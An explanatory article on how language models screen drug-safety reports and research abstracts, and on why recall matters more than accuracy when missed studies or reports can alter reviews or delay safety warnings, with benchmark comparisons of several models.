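# Missed signals when language models screen safety reports and scientific literature

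## How a screening system works and where an item can be lost

Screening means going through a large collection of documents and deciding which ones a person should read and which to set aside. Drug regulators screen reports of side effects, hospitals screen their incident logs, and researchers screen the abstracts of published papers. People in all these fields are now testing or using large language models for the first reading. These programs learn from very large amounts of text and can apply written instructions to a new document. Triage is a related task that sets the order or urgency in which people read items, and it need not discard any.

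Language models are attractive for screening safety reports because there are so many to read. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to process about 6 million adverse event reports a year (reports of harm that followed the use of a product) across seven databases, which it began merging into one platform in March 2026. Reading a year's reports at one minute each would take 100,000 hours. In *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026) found 83 empirical studies of language models as support tools for this kind of work.

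A screen that keeps an irrelevant item (a false alarm) wastes a few minutes of a reader's time. If it discards an item that mattered (a miss), nobody may ever open that item again, so most people who run a screen would accept several false alarms to avoid one miss.

### A drug report, a log entry and an abstract

Three invented items illustrate the material. In the first, a pharmacist writes to a regulator about a 71-year-old woman who started a new blood pressure tablet and came to hospital three weeks later with yellow skin and abnormal liver tests. She had also taken an antibiotic that month. This is a case report, which describes a suspected side effect in one patient. Either drug might have caused the liver problem, or neither.

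Suppose a night nurse records in the hospital's incident system that an infusion pump ran at ten times the ordered rate for forty minutes, that staff stopped it and called a doctor, and that the patient went to intensive care. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety experts review such free-text entries every day to decide which events the hospital must report by law. Minnesota, for example, lists 29 reportable adverse health events. Whether the pump event is reportable may depend on how badly the overdose hurt the patient, which the nurse could not know at the end of the shift.

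The last item is an abstract describing a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 240 adults with chronic back pain to supervised exercise or usual care. A team collecting trials of exercise in people over 65 cannot tell from the abstract whether the paper gives separate results for its older participants, but might be able to tell from the full text.

None of these texts contains the fact that would settle the matter, so whoever designs the screen has to decide at almost every step what happens to doubtful items.

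### From intake to the discard pile

The process starts with collection. A regulator receives forms from patients, clinicians and manufacturers, while a research team searches databases of papers by keyword. If the search misses a paper, it never reaches the model, and tests of the model will not reveal the loss because they cover only what the team collected.

Software then prepares the text by turning scanned pages into characters, removing names and merging duplicates. The FDA lists AI-based redaction and digitization tools among the features of its new platform. A bad scan or an excessive redaction can delete the word that made a report important. In research databases, a more ordinary problem is a missing abstract. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, had 1,484 records left after abstract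 screening, 602 of which had no abstract. The reviewers sent such records to people. Discarding every record without an abstract would have removed two in five of the records they went on to consider.

Next, the model compares the item with written criteria. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool that does this in the usual way. The user pastes in the review plan, including the kinds of patients, treatments and outcomes that qualify. A language model rewrites the plan as a screening instruction, which the user can edit. For each title and abstract, the model then returns the probability that the paper belongs in the review, a list of reasons, and supporting passages.

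*Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) describes a pipeline that counts a paper as relevant only if it meets every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion applies. One wrong judgement on one criterion is therefore enough to discard a relevant paper. Suppose there are six criteria and the model judges each of them correctly for 99% of relevant papers. If the errors are independent, the model judges all six correctly for about 94% of relevant papers (0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94), so the screen loses about 6% of them.

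Human screeners are taught a more lenient rule. In training slides for the health researchers who write its reviews, Cochrane (2022) tells them to ask whether a record *could* meet all the criteria, and to "remove obviously irrelevant studies, but be inclusive". The back pain abstract could meet the criteria, so a screener following this rule would keep it. A model instructed to keep only papers that do meet them might well discard it.

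The model may output a yes or no, a score, or both. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) presents a pipeline that requires a decision and a confidence score for each abstract. The paper also tests whether answers given with, for example, 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, and finds that this calibration is limited. Such scores are safer to treat as a rough ranking than as true probabilities.

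A score needs a cut-off, and a person usually picks it. The browser tool offers a slider and previews how many records each setting would keep and exclude. The preview shows the workload but not how many relevant papers fall below the cut-off, since nobody has identified them yet. *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery* (2026) sorted 3,233 papers by the average score of two models and set the cut-off at 0.90, where the curve of scores began to bend. This kept 569 papers and missed about 9% of those that a consensus of human judges considered relevant. The paper describes this result as excellent for a quick search for software tools, and it may be. But the bend reflects how the models' scores are distributed, so a cut-off placed there doesn't account for how much harm a missed paper would do.

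People review the items above the cut-off, and the rest are discarded. Better designs handle uncertain cases separately. Han and colleagues built a test environment in which a model can request missing facts before it answers, and can return "uncertain" when the reporting rules are unclear, which should send the event to a person. The reviewers of teaching evaluations ran two models separately on each record and gave people the cases on which the models disagreed.

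Sometimes the model returns an answer that the software cannot interpret, or the connection fails. If the software records this as a score of zero, the item is discarded without being judged. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, recommend that such items go back to a human reviewer and that evaluations count them as kept.

Discarded items are often recorded only as a count. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review*, a set of standards for its authors, requires a specific reason for excluding a study that readers might expect to find in the review. For papers excluded at the title and abstract stage, it requires only a count. Language models could improve on this by writing a short explanation for every decision at little cost. The pipeline in *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* lets researchers inspect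 a sample of these explanations, but someone still has to read them.

### Automatic exclusion, ranking and second opinions

Whether an item can vanish depends less on the model than on what people do with its answer.

With automatic exclusion, nobody reviews the items the model rejects. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) calculated the effect on one review if its fine-tuned model had screened the studies first. Human screeners would have read only 13.62% of the irrelevant studies, but they would never have seen 8.82% of the relevant ones.

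The model can also rank items by likely relevance, and people read from the top. If they read the whole list, they still reach the relevant items with low scores, only later. But ranking is usually meant to let readers stop early, and they then miss any relevant items further down, just as they would with a cut-off.

A model can also give a second opinion alongside a human reader. The person and the model judge every item separately, and someone resolves the disagreements, as with two human screeners. The model cannot remove an item by itself, and it can catch one that a tired reader rejected. This protection depends on the rule for combining the two answers. Suppose the person and the model each catch 95 of every 100 relevant items, and their errors are independent. The pair loses about one relevant item in 400 if a "yes" from either is enough to keep an item, but nearly one in ten if both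 must answer "yes", which is worse than either alone. Real errors are probably not independent, since a vague abstract can mislead both readers, so the first rule probably helps less than this example suggests.

Two models checking each other protect less against missed records than a model paired with a person. When both models reject the same record, no disagreement alerts a person to check it.

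### Measuring a screen

Take a screen that receives 10,000 items, of which 100 are relevant, meaning that a careful expert would want to keep them. The share of relevant items among everything that comes in is the prevalence, here 1%. Every item ends in one of four ways:

| | Screen keeps | Screen discards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 95 (correctly kept) | 5 (misses) | 100 |
| Irrelevant | 990 (false alarms) | 8,910 (correctly discarded) | 9,900 |
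| Total | 1,085 | 8,915 | 10,000 |

Recall, which medical papers usually call sensitivity, is the share of relevant items that the screen keeps, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. Specificity is the share of irrelevant items that it discards, here 8,910 out of 9,900, or 90%. The specially trained model described above had a recall of about 91% and a specificity of about 86%.

The human readers now have 1,085 items to read instead of 10,000, a reduction of 89%. Precision, the share of kept items that are relevant, is 95 out of 1,085, or just under 9%, so they read about eleven items for each relevant one. Precision is this low mainly because prevalence is low. If 1,000 of the 10,000 items were relevant, the same recall and specificity would give 950 relevant items and 900 false alarms, and precision would rise to 51%. Precision in one collection is therefore a poor guide to precision in another.

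Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the most familiar measure and the most misleading here. The screen in the table made 95 plus 8,910 correct decisions, for an accuracy of about 90%. A program that discarded all 10,000 items would be correct 9,900 times, for an accuracy of 99%.

This happens in real evaluations too. Madeyski and colleagues re-examined a 2025 benchmark by Delgado-Chaves and colleagues, in which gemma:7b, a small open model from 2024, reached 96.17% accuracy on one review without finding any of the 172 relevant papers. Another small 2024 model, llama3.1:8b, found 82 of them but scored lower, at 91.80%, because it also flagged 281 irrelevant ones. Both models are long out of date and their results can't be applied to current ones, but accuracy still has this flaw as a measure. Of the 29 papers on language model screening that Madeyski and colleagues examined,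 17 reported accuracy and only 7 gave all four counts, from which readers can calculate any other measure they need.

Recall depends on a reference standard that defines which items are relevant, and that standard usually comes from people, who also overlook things. If the human judges wrongly rejected a paper and the model rejected it too, the evaluation counts the model's decision as correct.

### What a loss means for a review and for drug safety

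The need for nearly complete recall is clearest in a systematic review. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chapter I* of the Cochrane Handbook that such a review answers a specific research question by collating the evidence that fits criteria set in advance. The reviewers first write their methods in a protocol, so that they cannot pick the studies they like. Cochrane is an international network that produces these reviews for health care, and the World Health Organization has used dozens of them for its guidelines on breastfeeding and malaria. A full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, which explains the interest in faster screening.

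A review makes a claim about a whole body of evidence, so it needs to include nearly all of it. If a screen loses one eligible trial in ten at random, the combined result becomes somewhat less certain. Losses that follow a pattern do more damage. Suppose a team is studying a side effect, and the screen discards trials whose abstracts do not mention it. Trials that found the side effect may be more likely to mention it, in which case the review will overstate how common it is, and statistical analysis of the remaining trials will not correct the error. For a related reason, Cochrane forbids human reviewers to exclude a study merely because it reports its outcomes in an unusable form.

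Cochrane also requires at least two people to decide independently whether each study is eligible. For the initial screening of titles and abstracts, it considers a second independent reader desirable but not mandatory. The rules therefore require the least double-checking and record-keeping at the stage where a language model is most likely to take over.

Drug safety staff instead look for safety signals, which the FDA describes as patterns or clusters of adverse events that might indicate unknown risks. Each quarter, the FDA posts the new potential signals of serious risk it has identified. A missed report is a single case report that the screen discarded, such as the pharmacist's letter about the woman with yellow skin. A missed signal is a pattern across reports that nobody noticed. A screen can cause one by discarding several similar reports, or only a few if the reaction is very rare.

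## What a miss costs compared with a false alarm

Every cut-off implies a weight for a missed item relative to a false alarm, even if nobody chose that weight deliberately. The weight can be calculated with a little algebra.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that an item is relevant. If the screen keeps the item, there is a chance of 1 − p that it wastes a reader's time, so keeping it costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average, where C_FA is the cost of one false alarm. Discarding it costs p × C_miss on average, where C_miss is the cost of one miss. Keeping the item is cheaper when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to:

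p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The right threshold for keeping an item depends only on how many false alarms one would accept to avoid one miss. If that number is 10, the screen should keep any item with more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being relevant. If it is 100, the threshold falls to 1 in 101, or about 1%. A 50% threshold makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

The rapid search for software tools described earlier set its cut-off at 0.90. If that score were a true probability, the cut-off would make sense only if one false alarm were as bad as nine misses, and nobody running a search would weigh them that way. But the score was an average of two models' ratings, so an item scoring 0.90 may have a much lower chance of being relevant. Anyone applying the rule therefore has to check how often items with a given score are relevant, using a sample that people have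 read.

Choosing the ratio is harder, but reading time gives a sense of scale. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) put the time a person spends screening one paper at about 89 seconds. Avoiding a missed study is then worth about 15 minutes of reading at a ratio of 10 to 1, and about two and a half hours at 100 to 1. An average systematic review takes 67 weeks, so 15 minutes looks like a small amount of time to spend to avoid missing a study.

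Review teams act as if missing an eligible paper were much worse than reading an irrelevant one. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues, 2025) used the records of three published reviews. In the largest, on antibiotic use and resistant bacteria, people screened 21,116 records and found 25 eligible papers. They read 844 irrelevant records for each paper they included, which takes about 21 hours at 89 seconds per record, and a second reader doubles that. In the other two reviews, people read 207 and 97 irrelevant records for each included paper.

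If a miss counts as much as 10 false alarms, the formula implies that the team with 21,116 records should have read none of them. Missing all 25 relevant papers would have counted as 250 false alarms, compared with 21,091 for reading everything. This result is absurd because the formula gives every miss the same weight. That is reasonable for the last paper or two, but a review that misses every study can't answer its question. Even so, under this formula, reading everything is better than reading nothing only if a miss counts as much as about 844 false alarms, which is far more than 10. Either reviewers value finding a study far more than avoiding ten unnecessary abstracts, or reading everything is wasteful, and we can't tell which from these figures alone.

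### How the choice of measure picks the model

Most evaluations of screening models ignore the consequences of a miss. Of the 29 papers that Madeyski and colleagues examined, five claimed to measure savings in workload. All five counted the irrelevant papers that nobody had to read and allowed for the time lost on false alarms. They applied no penalty when the model discarded a relevant paper, so a model that discarded everything would be rated as saving the most work.

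Ten of the 29 papers treated misses and false alarms differently, but they had no common approach. One weighted a miss 30 times as heavily as a false alarm, another required a recall of at least 95%, and six only mentioned the importance of recall or the danger of losing evidence. The 29 papers are a convenience sample, drawn from two earlier reviews and the researchers' own searches, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

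Gemma:7b, a small 2024 model, reached 96% accuracy on one review while finding none of its 172 relevant papers. It looks worse once misses count more than false alarms. If one miss counts as 10 false alarms, its errors are equivalent to 1,720 false alarms, compared with 1,181 for llama3.1:8b, which had lower accuracy. Reading all the papers would be equivalent to 4,329, so llama3.1:8b is the best choice at this ratio, even though it misses 52% of the relevant papers. Few review teams would accept that loss, so 10 to 1 may be too low for them. Reading everything becomes the better option only when a miss counts as more than about 45 false alarms.

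The choice of measure matters even more in a 2025 benchmark that tested nine models on 24 software engineering reviews. One of them covered 9,695 papers, of which 515 were relevant. The first four columns of figures below come from the re-analysis by Madeyski and colleagues. The last two add up the errors, counting each false alarm as one unit.

| Model | Accuracy | Misses | Share of relevant papers lost | False alarms | Cost at 10 to 1 | Cost at 100 to 1 |
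|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.4% | 326 | 63.3% | 213 | 3,473 | 32,813 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 226 | 43.9% | 331 | 2,591 | 22,931 |
| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 30 | 5.8% | 1,743 | 2,043 | 4,743 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21.5% | 10 | 1.9% | 7,598 | 7,698 | 8,598 |
| Ministral 8B (kept everything) | 5.3% | 0 | 0% | 9,180 | 9,180 | 9,180 |

Someone choosing a model by accuracy would pick Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misses 63.3% of the relevant papers. GPT-4o is almost 13 percentage points less accurate but misses only 5.8%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are out of date, although Huotala and colleagues found newer models only marginally better when they reran the benchmark in 2026.

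Madeyski and colleagues want a single number that reflects both chance and cost. They start from the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely a screen's decisions follow the correct ones. It runs from −1 to 1, and a screen that does no better than guessing scores about 0. The ordinary coefficient treats both kinds of error alike, and in the 9,695-paper review it favours GPT-4.1 mini, which loses 43.9% of the evidence. The weighted version counts each relevant paper w times. With K for relevant papers kept, M for misses, F for false alarms and D for irrelevant papers discarded, the formula is:

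WMCC = w(K × D − F × M) / √[(wK + F)(wK + wM)(D + F)(D + wM)]

When w is 1, the weighted coefficient equals the ordinary one. Setting w to 10 changes the ranking, with GPT-4o scoring 0.724 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.604. The weighted coefficient also lowers GPT-4.1 nano's score, to 0.228, because it found 20 more papers than GPT-4o but raised almost 6,000 more false alarms.

Madeyski and colleagues propose 10 as the default weight but admit they have "no independent rationale for this value". As partial support, they report that the weighted and ordinary coefficients ranked different models first in 12 of the 22 reviews where they could compare them. In all 12, the more thorough model moved ahead before the weight reached 7, at a median weight of about 2.7. A weight of 10 is therefore a safe choice for avoiding models that lose a lot of evidence, but these results don't show that losing a study is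 as bad as ten false alarms.

The weight in the formula is also different from the cost ratio in the decision rule. With the counts in the table, the coefficient ranks GPT-4o above GPT-4.1 mini once the weight exceeds about 3.3, but GPT-4o's errors have the lower total cost only when the cost ratio is above 7.2. With both set to 5, the coefficient therefore ranks GPT-4o higher even though its errors cost more (1,893 against 1,461). Madeyski and colleagues report another case, from a 2024 test of ChatGPT, in which the coefficient ranks one setting well above another despite two more misses and a slightly higher total cost, because it also rewards correctly discarding irrelevant papers.

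For a team choosing a screen, it is simpler to add up the weighted misses and false alarms at several ratios, which uses the same four counts. Among the five models in the table, GPT-4o has the lowest total when a miss counts for between 7.2 and about 248 times as much as a false alarm. Above that, it is better for people to read everything themselves. The team doesn't need an exact ratio, only to judge whether it is below 7.2, above about 248, or in between.

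### What a lost study does to a review

How heavily to penalize a miss relative to a false alarm depends on how often missing a study changes a review's conclusion. Systematic reviews often combine their studies' results statistically in a meta-analysis, which gives larger and more precise studies more weight. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (Kusa, Zuccon and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the effect of missing studies with five invented trials. Combined, the trials show that an event is 2.65 times as common in the treated group as in the control group. A review that found only one of the five would have a recall of 20%, whichever trial it found. One trial carries 63% of the weight and gives a ratio of 2.63 on its own, so a review that found only that trial would reach almost the same result. If the review instead found only the trial with the least weight, the ratio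 would be 0.52 and the conclusion would reverse.

Kusa and colleagues deleted publications at random from 32 Cochrane reviews, which reported a total of 824 results, and averaged the effects over 20 runs. Deleting one publication from each review changed 4.6% of the results. Deleting five from each changed 24% and lowered average recall to 63%.

These percentages include even very small changes, as long as they were larger than a rounding error. With five publications removed, the average relative difference was 10%. But half of the results rested on only one or two studies, so removing a few publications could leave no data to calculate a result from. This happened to 80 of the roughly 200 results that changed when five publications were removed.

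In a much larger simulation, *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) recalculated 2,512 Cochrane meta-analyses as if the reviewers had used various real shortcuts to save time. The mildest shortcut was to search only PubMed, a large database of medical papers. This lost 11% of the studies, close to the 9% that the fine-tuned model in the previous section would have lost. In 19% of the meta-analyses, the combined result either moved by at least 5% or disappeared because no usable data remained. In about 10%, it moved by at least 20% or disappeared. Statistical significance changed or could no longer be calculated in 6.5%, but no result switched between significant benefit and significant harm.

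The studies outside PubMed also tended to be weaker. In 65% of them the method of assigning patients at random was doubtful or poorly described, compared with 49% of the studies in PubMed, so a few of the results that changed when they were left out may have become more accurate. The studies a language model misses won't necessarily be the weaker ones, and Marshall and colleagues warn that small or hard-to-find studies may matter more in reviews of side effects. Their figures show roughly how much damage losing one study in ten could do, but they can't be used to predict the damage from any particular screen.

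Smaller studies mostly also find that missing a typical paper does little harm. *The contribution of databases to the results of systematic reviews* reports very few changes in statistical significance when reviewers searched fewer databases. Reviewers may also find a missed paper another way. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* examined the studies that individual screeners had wrongly excluded in six selection processes. In four of the six, reviewers would have found the missing studies through reference lists or study registries, and in the other two, the conclusion would have stayed the same without them.

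Missing many studies can change a review's results. *Search methods for prognostic factor systematic reviews* reports that removing the studies a narrow search had missed changed two of four main meta-analyses. One, on whether patients returned to work, fell from ten studies to three. The other two stayed the same only because the missing studies had no data on those questions.

*Artificial Intelligence in Systematic Reviews*, a November 2025 conference abstract by Bishop, Sanderson and colleagues, reports on 29 records that an AI tool wrongly excluded when it judged full texts for three completed health reviews. Of these, 17 were the main publication of a study. The researchers thought that 12 of those 17 could have affected the review, for example because no other study covered the same group of patients or because the findings conflicted with the rest. This share is much higher than the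 simulations suggest, but the standard is looser, because the researchers judged whether a paper could have mattered and did not recalculate the results.

Most missed studies therefore have almost no effect on a review, but a few change its answer. A single penalty for every miss is a crude average. A team could set a lower cut-off for abstracts that report a large trial, or for questions on which it has found only one or two studies so far.

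### When a missed report delays a warning

Drug safety differs because the harm from a miss grows with time. Suppose 100,000 people a month start the new blood pressure tablet in the pharmacist's report about the woman with yellow skin. If the tablet causes serious liver injury in one person in 10,000, ten people are injured every month. Suppose also that doctors and pharmacists report one case in ten, the regulator investigates after three reports, and a warning then prevents further injuries. The investigation begins after about three months. If the screen discards one of the first three reports, the investigation begins a month later, and ten more people are injured.

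A ratio of 100 to 1 is too low for that report. If a false alarm takes five minutes to deal with, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 would mean that catching the report is worth about 830 hours of work, or roughly five months of one person's time. Many people would accept that to prevent ten serious liver injuries. The break-even probability would then be 0.01%. People would have to read tens of thousands of low-scoring reports by hand to check whether a model's scores are reliable at that level. When a miss matters this much, a regulator can more easily justify ranking the reports than discarding any of them.

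But the same report is far less useful once the regulator knows about the problem. The five hundredth account of a well-documented side effect adds little, and missing it might do no more harm than a few false alarms. The harm from a miss depends on what the safety staff already know, which can't be determined from the text of the report.

The harm also depends on which reports the screen misses. If it loses one liver report in ten at random, the average wait grows from three months to about 3.3, and roughly three more people are injured. Suppose instead that it discards every report in which a second drug could be to blame, as the antibiotic could in the woman's case, and that half of the liver reports mention such a drug. The average wait then doubles to six months, and 30 more people are injured.

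### When false alarms crowd out real cases

When a miss is rated much worse than a false alarm, the decision rule sets a low cut-off and sends more items to human readers. The rule counts each false alarm as a few lost minutes, but readers have limited time, and those minutes may leave a relevant item unread. A screen that discards almost nothing can therefore cause more misses than a stricter one.

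The screen from the previous section received 10,000 items, of which 100 were relevant, and kept 1,085 items including 95 relevant ones. Compare it with a more lenient screen that has a recall of 99% and a specificity of 70%. This one keeps 3,069 items, 99 of them relevant. If the staff read the kept items in order of arrival until their time runs out, they will on average find this many relevant items:

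| Items the staff can read | With the strict screen | With the lenient screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88 | 32 |
| 2,000 | 95 | 65 |
| 3,069 | 95 | 99 |

The lenient screen's better recall helps only if the staff can read more than about 2,945 items, or 96% of what it keeps. Tired readers may also overlook more, which would make the crowding worse.

Something close to this happened in the review of resistant bacteria. Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model that was one of those Sciurti and colleagues tested, kept 99.7% of the records that people had selected for full-text reading, but it also kept most of the others. The team would have had roughly 18,400 of the 21,116 records left to read, more than 700 for each of the 25 papers in the finished review. If they had time to read only 5,000 of those records, in no particular order, they would have found about seven of the 25 papers.

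The argument that false alarms crowd out relevant items depends on the order in which staff read. If they start with the highest scores, a lower cut-off only adds items to the end of the queue, where they cannot displace anything more promising. If reading hours are also fixed, how much worse a miss is than a false alarm doesn't affect which items to read. An item is worth reading if it is more likely to be relevant than the item it would displace or, where some misses are worse than others, if its probability of being relevant multiplied by the harm of missing it is higher. Crowding is therefore a good argument against a long unsorted queue, but only a weak reason to delete low-scoring items once the queue is sorted.

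Moving from the strict screen to the lenient one avoids four misses but adds 1,980 false alarms. Each avoided miss therefore requires reading 495 more false alarms, which takes about 12 hours at 89 seconds each. A team collecting studies for a quick overview would probably keep the strict screen, but a regulator looking for the first reports of a fatal reaction might well hire another reader.

### How much recall people expect

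Madeyski and colleagues recommend asking the people who will use a review how they weigh lost evidence against wasted effort. Existing surveys asked slightly different questions. Marshall and colleagues cite one by Wagner and colleagues, which surveyed 556 guideline developers and policy makers. The median risk respondents would accept of a rapid review giving a wrong answer was 10%.

Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, asked more directly about accuracy. The online survey ran from 3 June to 2 July 2025, was open to anyone with an interest or experience in AI and evidence synthesis, and drew 92 responses. For database searches, respondents expected recall of 85% to 95%, with no large difference between people working alone and people working with AI. For screening, the results cover only work with AI, and respondents expected recall of 85%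 to 92.5%. They wanted higher accuracy in systematic reviews than in quicker kinds of review.

The survey had only 92 respondents, all volunteers, so its results can't be generalized to all researchers, let alone to patients or others who depend on the reviews. Flemyng also notes that some respondents were confused about the meaning of recall and precision, and about the survey's distinction between high-confidence and low-confidence results. Because the questions on recall didn't give a number of hours for each level, the answers can't be used to calculate how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

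The respondents also supported AI provided that its errors do not affect a review's findings or conclusions. A recall of 90% cannot guarantee that. In a simulation by Marshall and colleagues, searching only PubMed kept 89% of the studies, but about one in ten meta-analyses still shifted by 20% or more or lost all their data.

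## How often models miss eligible studies in systematic reviews

Respondents to Flemyng's survey expected AI-assisted screening to find 85% to 92.5% of the relevant studies. In evaluations from 2025 and 2026, models found between about a third and all of them, and one model found 63% in one test and 97% in another. When some research teams tested people on the same records, the people missed roughly one eligible study in five.

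### The best result so far

The strongest evidence that models can screen better than people comes from otto-SR, an automated workflow that screens papers, extracts their data and assesses their risk of bias. Christian Cao of the University of Toronto leads the project. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the workflow screens with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025.

In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues ran otto-SR on 32,357 records from five published reviews and compared it with graduate-level researchers. They scored both against the decisions that the original review authors had made after reading the full texts. Otto-SR had a recall of 96.7% and the researchers 81.7%, so otto-SR missed about 3 of every 100 eligible studies and the researchers about 18. Specificity was almost equal, at 97.9% for otto-SR and 98.1% for the researchers.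 Over the whole collection, otto-SR would raise about 65 more false alarms than the researchers, which would take less than two hours to read at 89 seconds each. In a May 2026 conference abstract with the same title, Cao describes the human comparison as the traditional workflow with two screeners.

The team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. Two people checked every discrepancy. The median number of studies that otto-SR wrongly excluded per review was 0, with an interquartile range (the range of the middle half of the values) of 0 to 0.25. These figures suggest that it wrongly excluded no studies in nine reviews and at least one in each of the other three.

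Otto-SR also found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had 64. The difference may include studies published after the original search as well as oversights. After people verified the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it.

The comparison with people covers only five reviews, and otto-SR's developers ran it themselves. As of 2026 they had not released the tool to the public, so outside researchers can't easily repeat the test. The librarian who compiled the UBC Wiki page wrote in July 2025 that the tool could not be assessed without access. The check on the Cochrane reviews would also miss any eligible study that both otto-SR and the original authors discarded, because there would be no discrepancy to check.

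### Finding the last few studies

A recall of 96.7% still misses some eligible studies, and many review teams want to find all of them. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, tested models against that goal. They repeated the database searches of 25 recent Cochrane reviews, which produced 144,120 abstracts, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) to rank each review's abstracts by how likely they were to qualify. They decided beforehand to call a ranking highly useful if it placed every included study in the top 500 or the top 15%.

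GPT-5 ranked 79% of the 535 main reports in the top 15% of abstracts, which left 110 further down. Readers would have had to go through 89% of the abstracts to find them all. GPT-5 did worse on the 588 supplementary publications, such as protocols and interim findings, ranking 65% of them in the top 15%. Missing one of these usually matters less, because a team that has the main report can often use it to find the protocol.

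Sung and colleagues also tried ASReview, a machine learning tool that learns from each decision a reviewer makes, on ten of the reviews. It brought up 89% of the 419 included publications within the first 500 abstracts of each review. The researchers stopped there, so the other 46 might have appeared soon after. They could not explain why GPT-5 ranked some included studies so low, and they acknowledge that a better prompt might have helped. Their test was also very demanding, because one badly ranked study is enough to fail it. A screen with otto-SR's recall would have missed about 37 of the 1,123 publications and also failed.

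When a review has few eligible studies, a model may find all of them partly by luck. *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* (Oami, Okada and Nakada, 2025) tested four 2024 models on 16,669 records for five questions in a Japanese sepsis guideline. Of those records, 41 were eligible. Combined across the five questions, recall was 85% for GPT-4o, 88% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 94% for both Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

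In raw counts, Gemini and Claude found all 41 eligible studies, Llama found 39 and GPT-4o found 37. The combined figures are probably lower because the statistical method allows for very small groups, and two of the questions had only four eligible studies each. For Gemini and Claude, the confidence interval runs from 81% to 98%, so either model could still miss nearly one in five eligible studies over the long run. Claude found every study but also kept about 20% of the irrelevant records, or some 3,300, compared with about 500 for GPT-4o.

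Models that find every relevant record in a small test may still miss some in the full collection. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on their own review of how researchers automate literature reviews. Their search returned 42,981 records. They labelled 2,000 by hand, found 52 relevant, and chose a combination of models that found every relevant record in the part of this sample they had set aside for evaluation. They then applied the combination to the other 40,981 records, and it discarded 36,816.

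The researchers read a random 500 of the discarded records and found two relevant ones. They describe this rate of 0.4% as low, but 0.4% of the 36,816 discarded records is about 147 papers. The combination had kept 1,767 relevant papers, so its recall on the full collection was probably closer to 92% than to 100%. Because the estimate rests on only two papers, the actual number of relevant papers missed could be anywhere from 20 to 500.

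### Why the results differ so much

Huotala and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, the model otto-SR uses for screening, on 34,528 papers from 24 software engineering reviews and measured a recall of only 63%. The subject, criteria and instructions differed from otto-SR's.

In that benchmark, results depended far more on the review than on the model. Averaged over nine models, the share of relevant papers missed ranged from 18% to 85% across reviews. Huotala and colleagues also calculated the odds of a correct decision, using a smaller sample and 15 models. The odds were about a third lower for the worst model than for the best, but about 500 times lower for the hardest review than for the easiest. Part of that gap arises because only about 3% of the papers in the easiest review were relevant, and low prevalence inflates accuracy.

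Eligibility criteria are often clearer in medicine than in software engineering. A Cochrane review typically specifies the patients, treatment, comparison and study type, and a trial's abstract usually mentions all four. One of the software engineering reviews excluded papers that mention its topic only in an introductory statement, and the models disagreed widely about which papers those were.

But recall also varies a lot among health reviews. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) reports a recall of 72% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on reviews of seven pathogens. Recall was lowest for Marburg virus, at 64%, and highest for Zika, at 77%. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, which covers five health reviews, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash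 found 90% to 100% of the eligible studies, while Qwen 2.5 found 77% to 89%. Huotala and colleagues also cite a 2026 test by Behrouzian and colleagues on 1,000 abstracts from Cochrane's collection, in which GPT-5.1's recall ranged from 32% to 72%. Qiu and colleagues (2026) reported 100% recall in health technology assessment, after tuning their method on one study and validating it on two more.

The wording of a prompt can affect recall as much as the subject of the review does. In *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026) wrote 515 prompts and tested them with three open-weight models from 2024 on four medical reviews. They screened titles and abstracts separately, for a total of 12,360 runs. Mean recall was 83.6%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Average recall ranged from 36% to 99%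 across prompts but differed by only 4 points across the four reviews.

Models in these runs often achieved high recall by keeping too many papers. Specificity averaged about 39%, so the models kept about 61% of the irrelevant papers. A program that kept 61% of all papers at random would have a recall of 61%, so reading the text added only about 23 points. The prompts with the best balance between recall and precision had a recall of 72% and a specificity of 66%. Models generally kept fewer papers when given more information about the review than when given short prompts. Zabaleta and Lin also found that detailed instructions improved the overall balance. When their prompt required explicit reasoning about inclusion and exclusion, a combined score that favours recall over precision rose by 29%.

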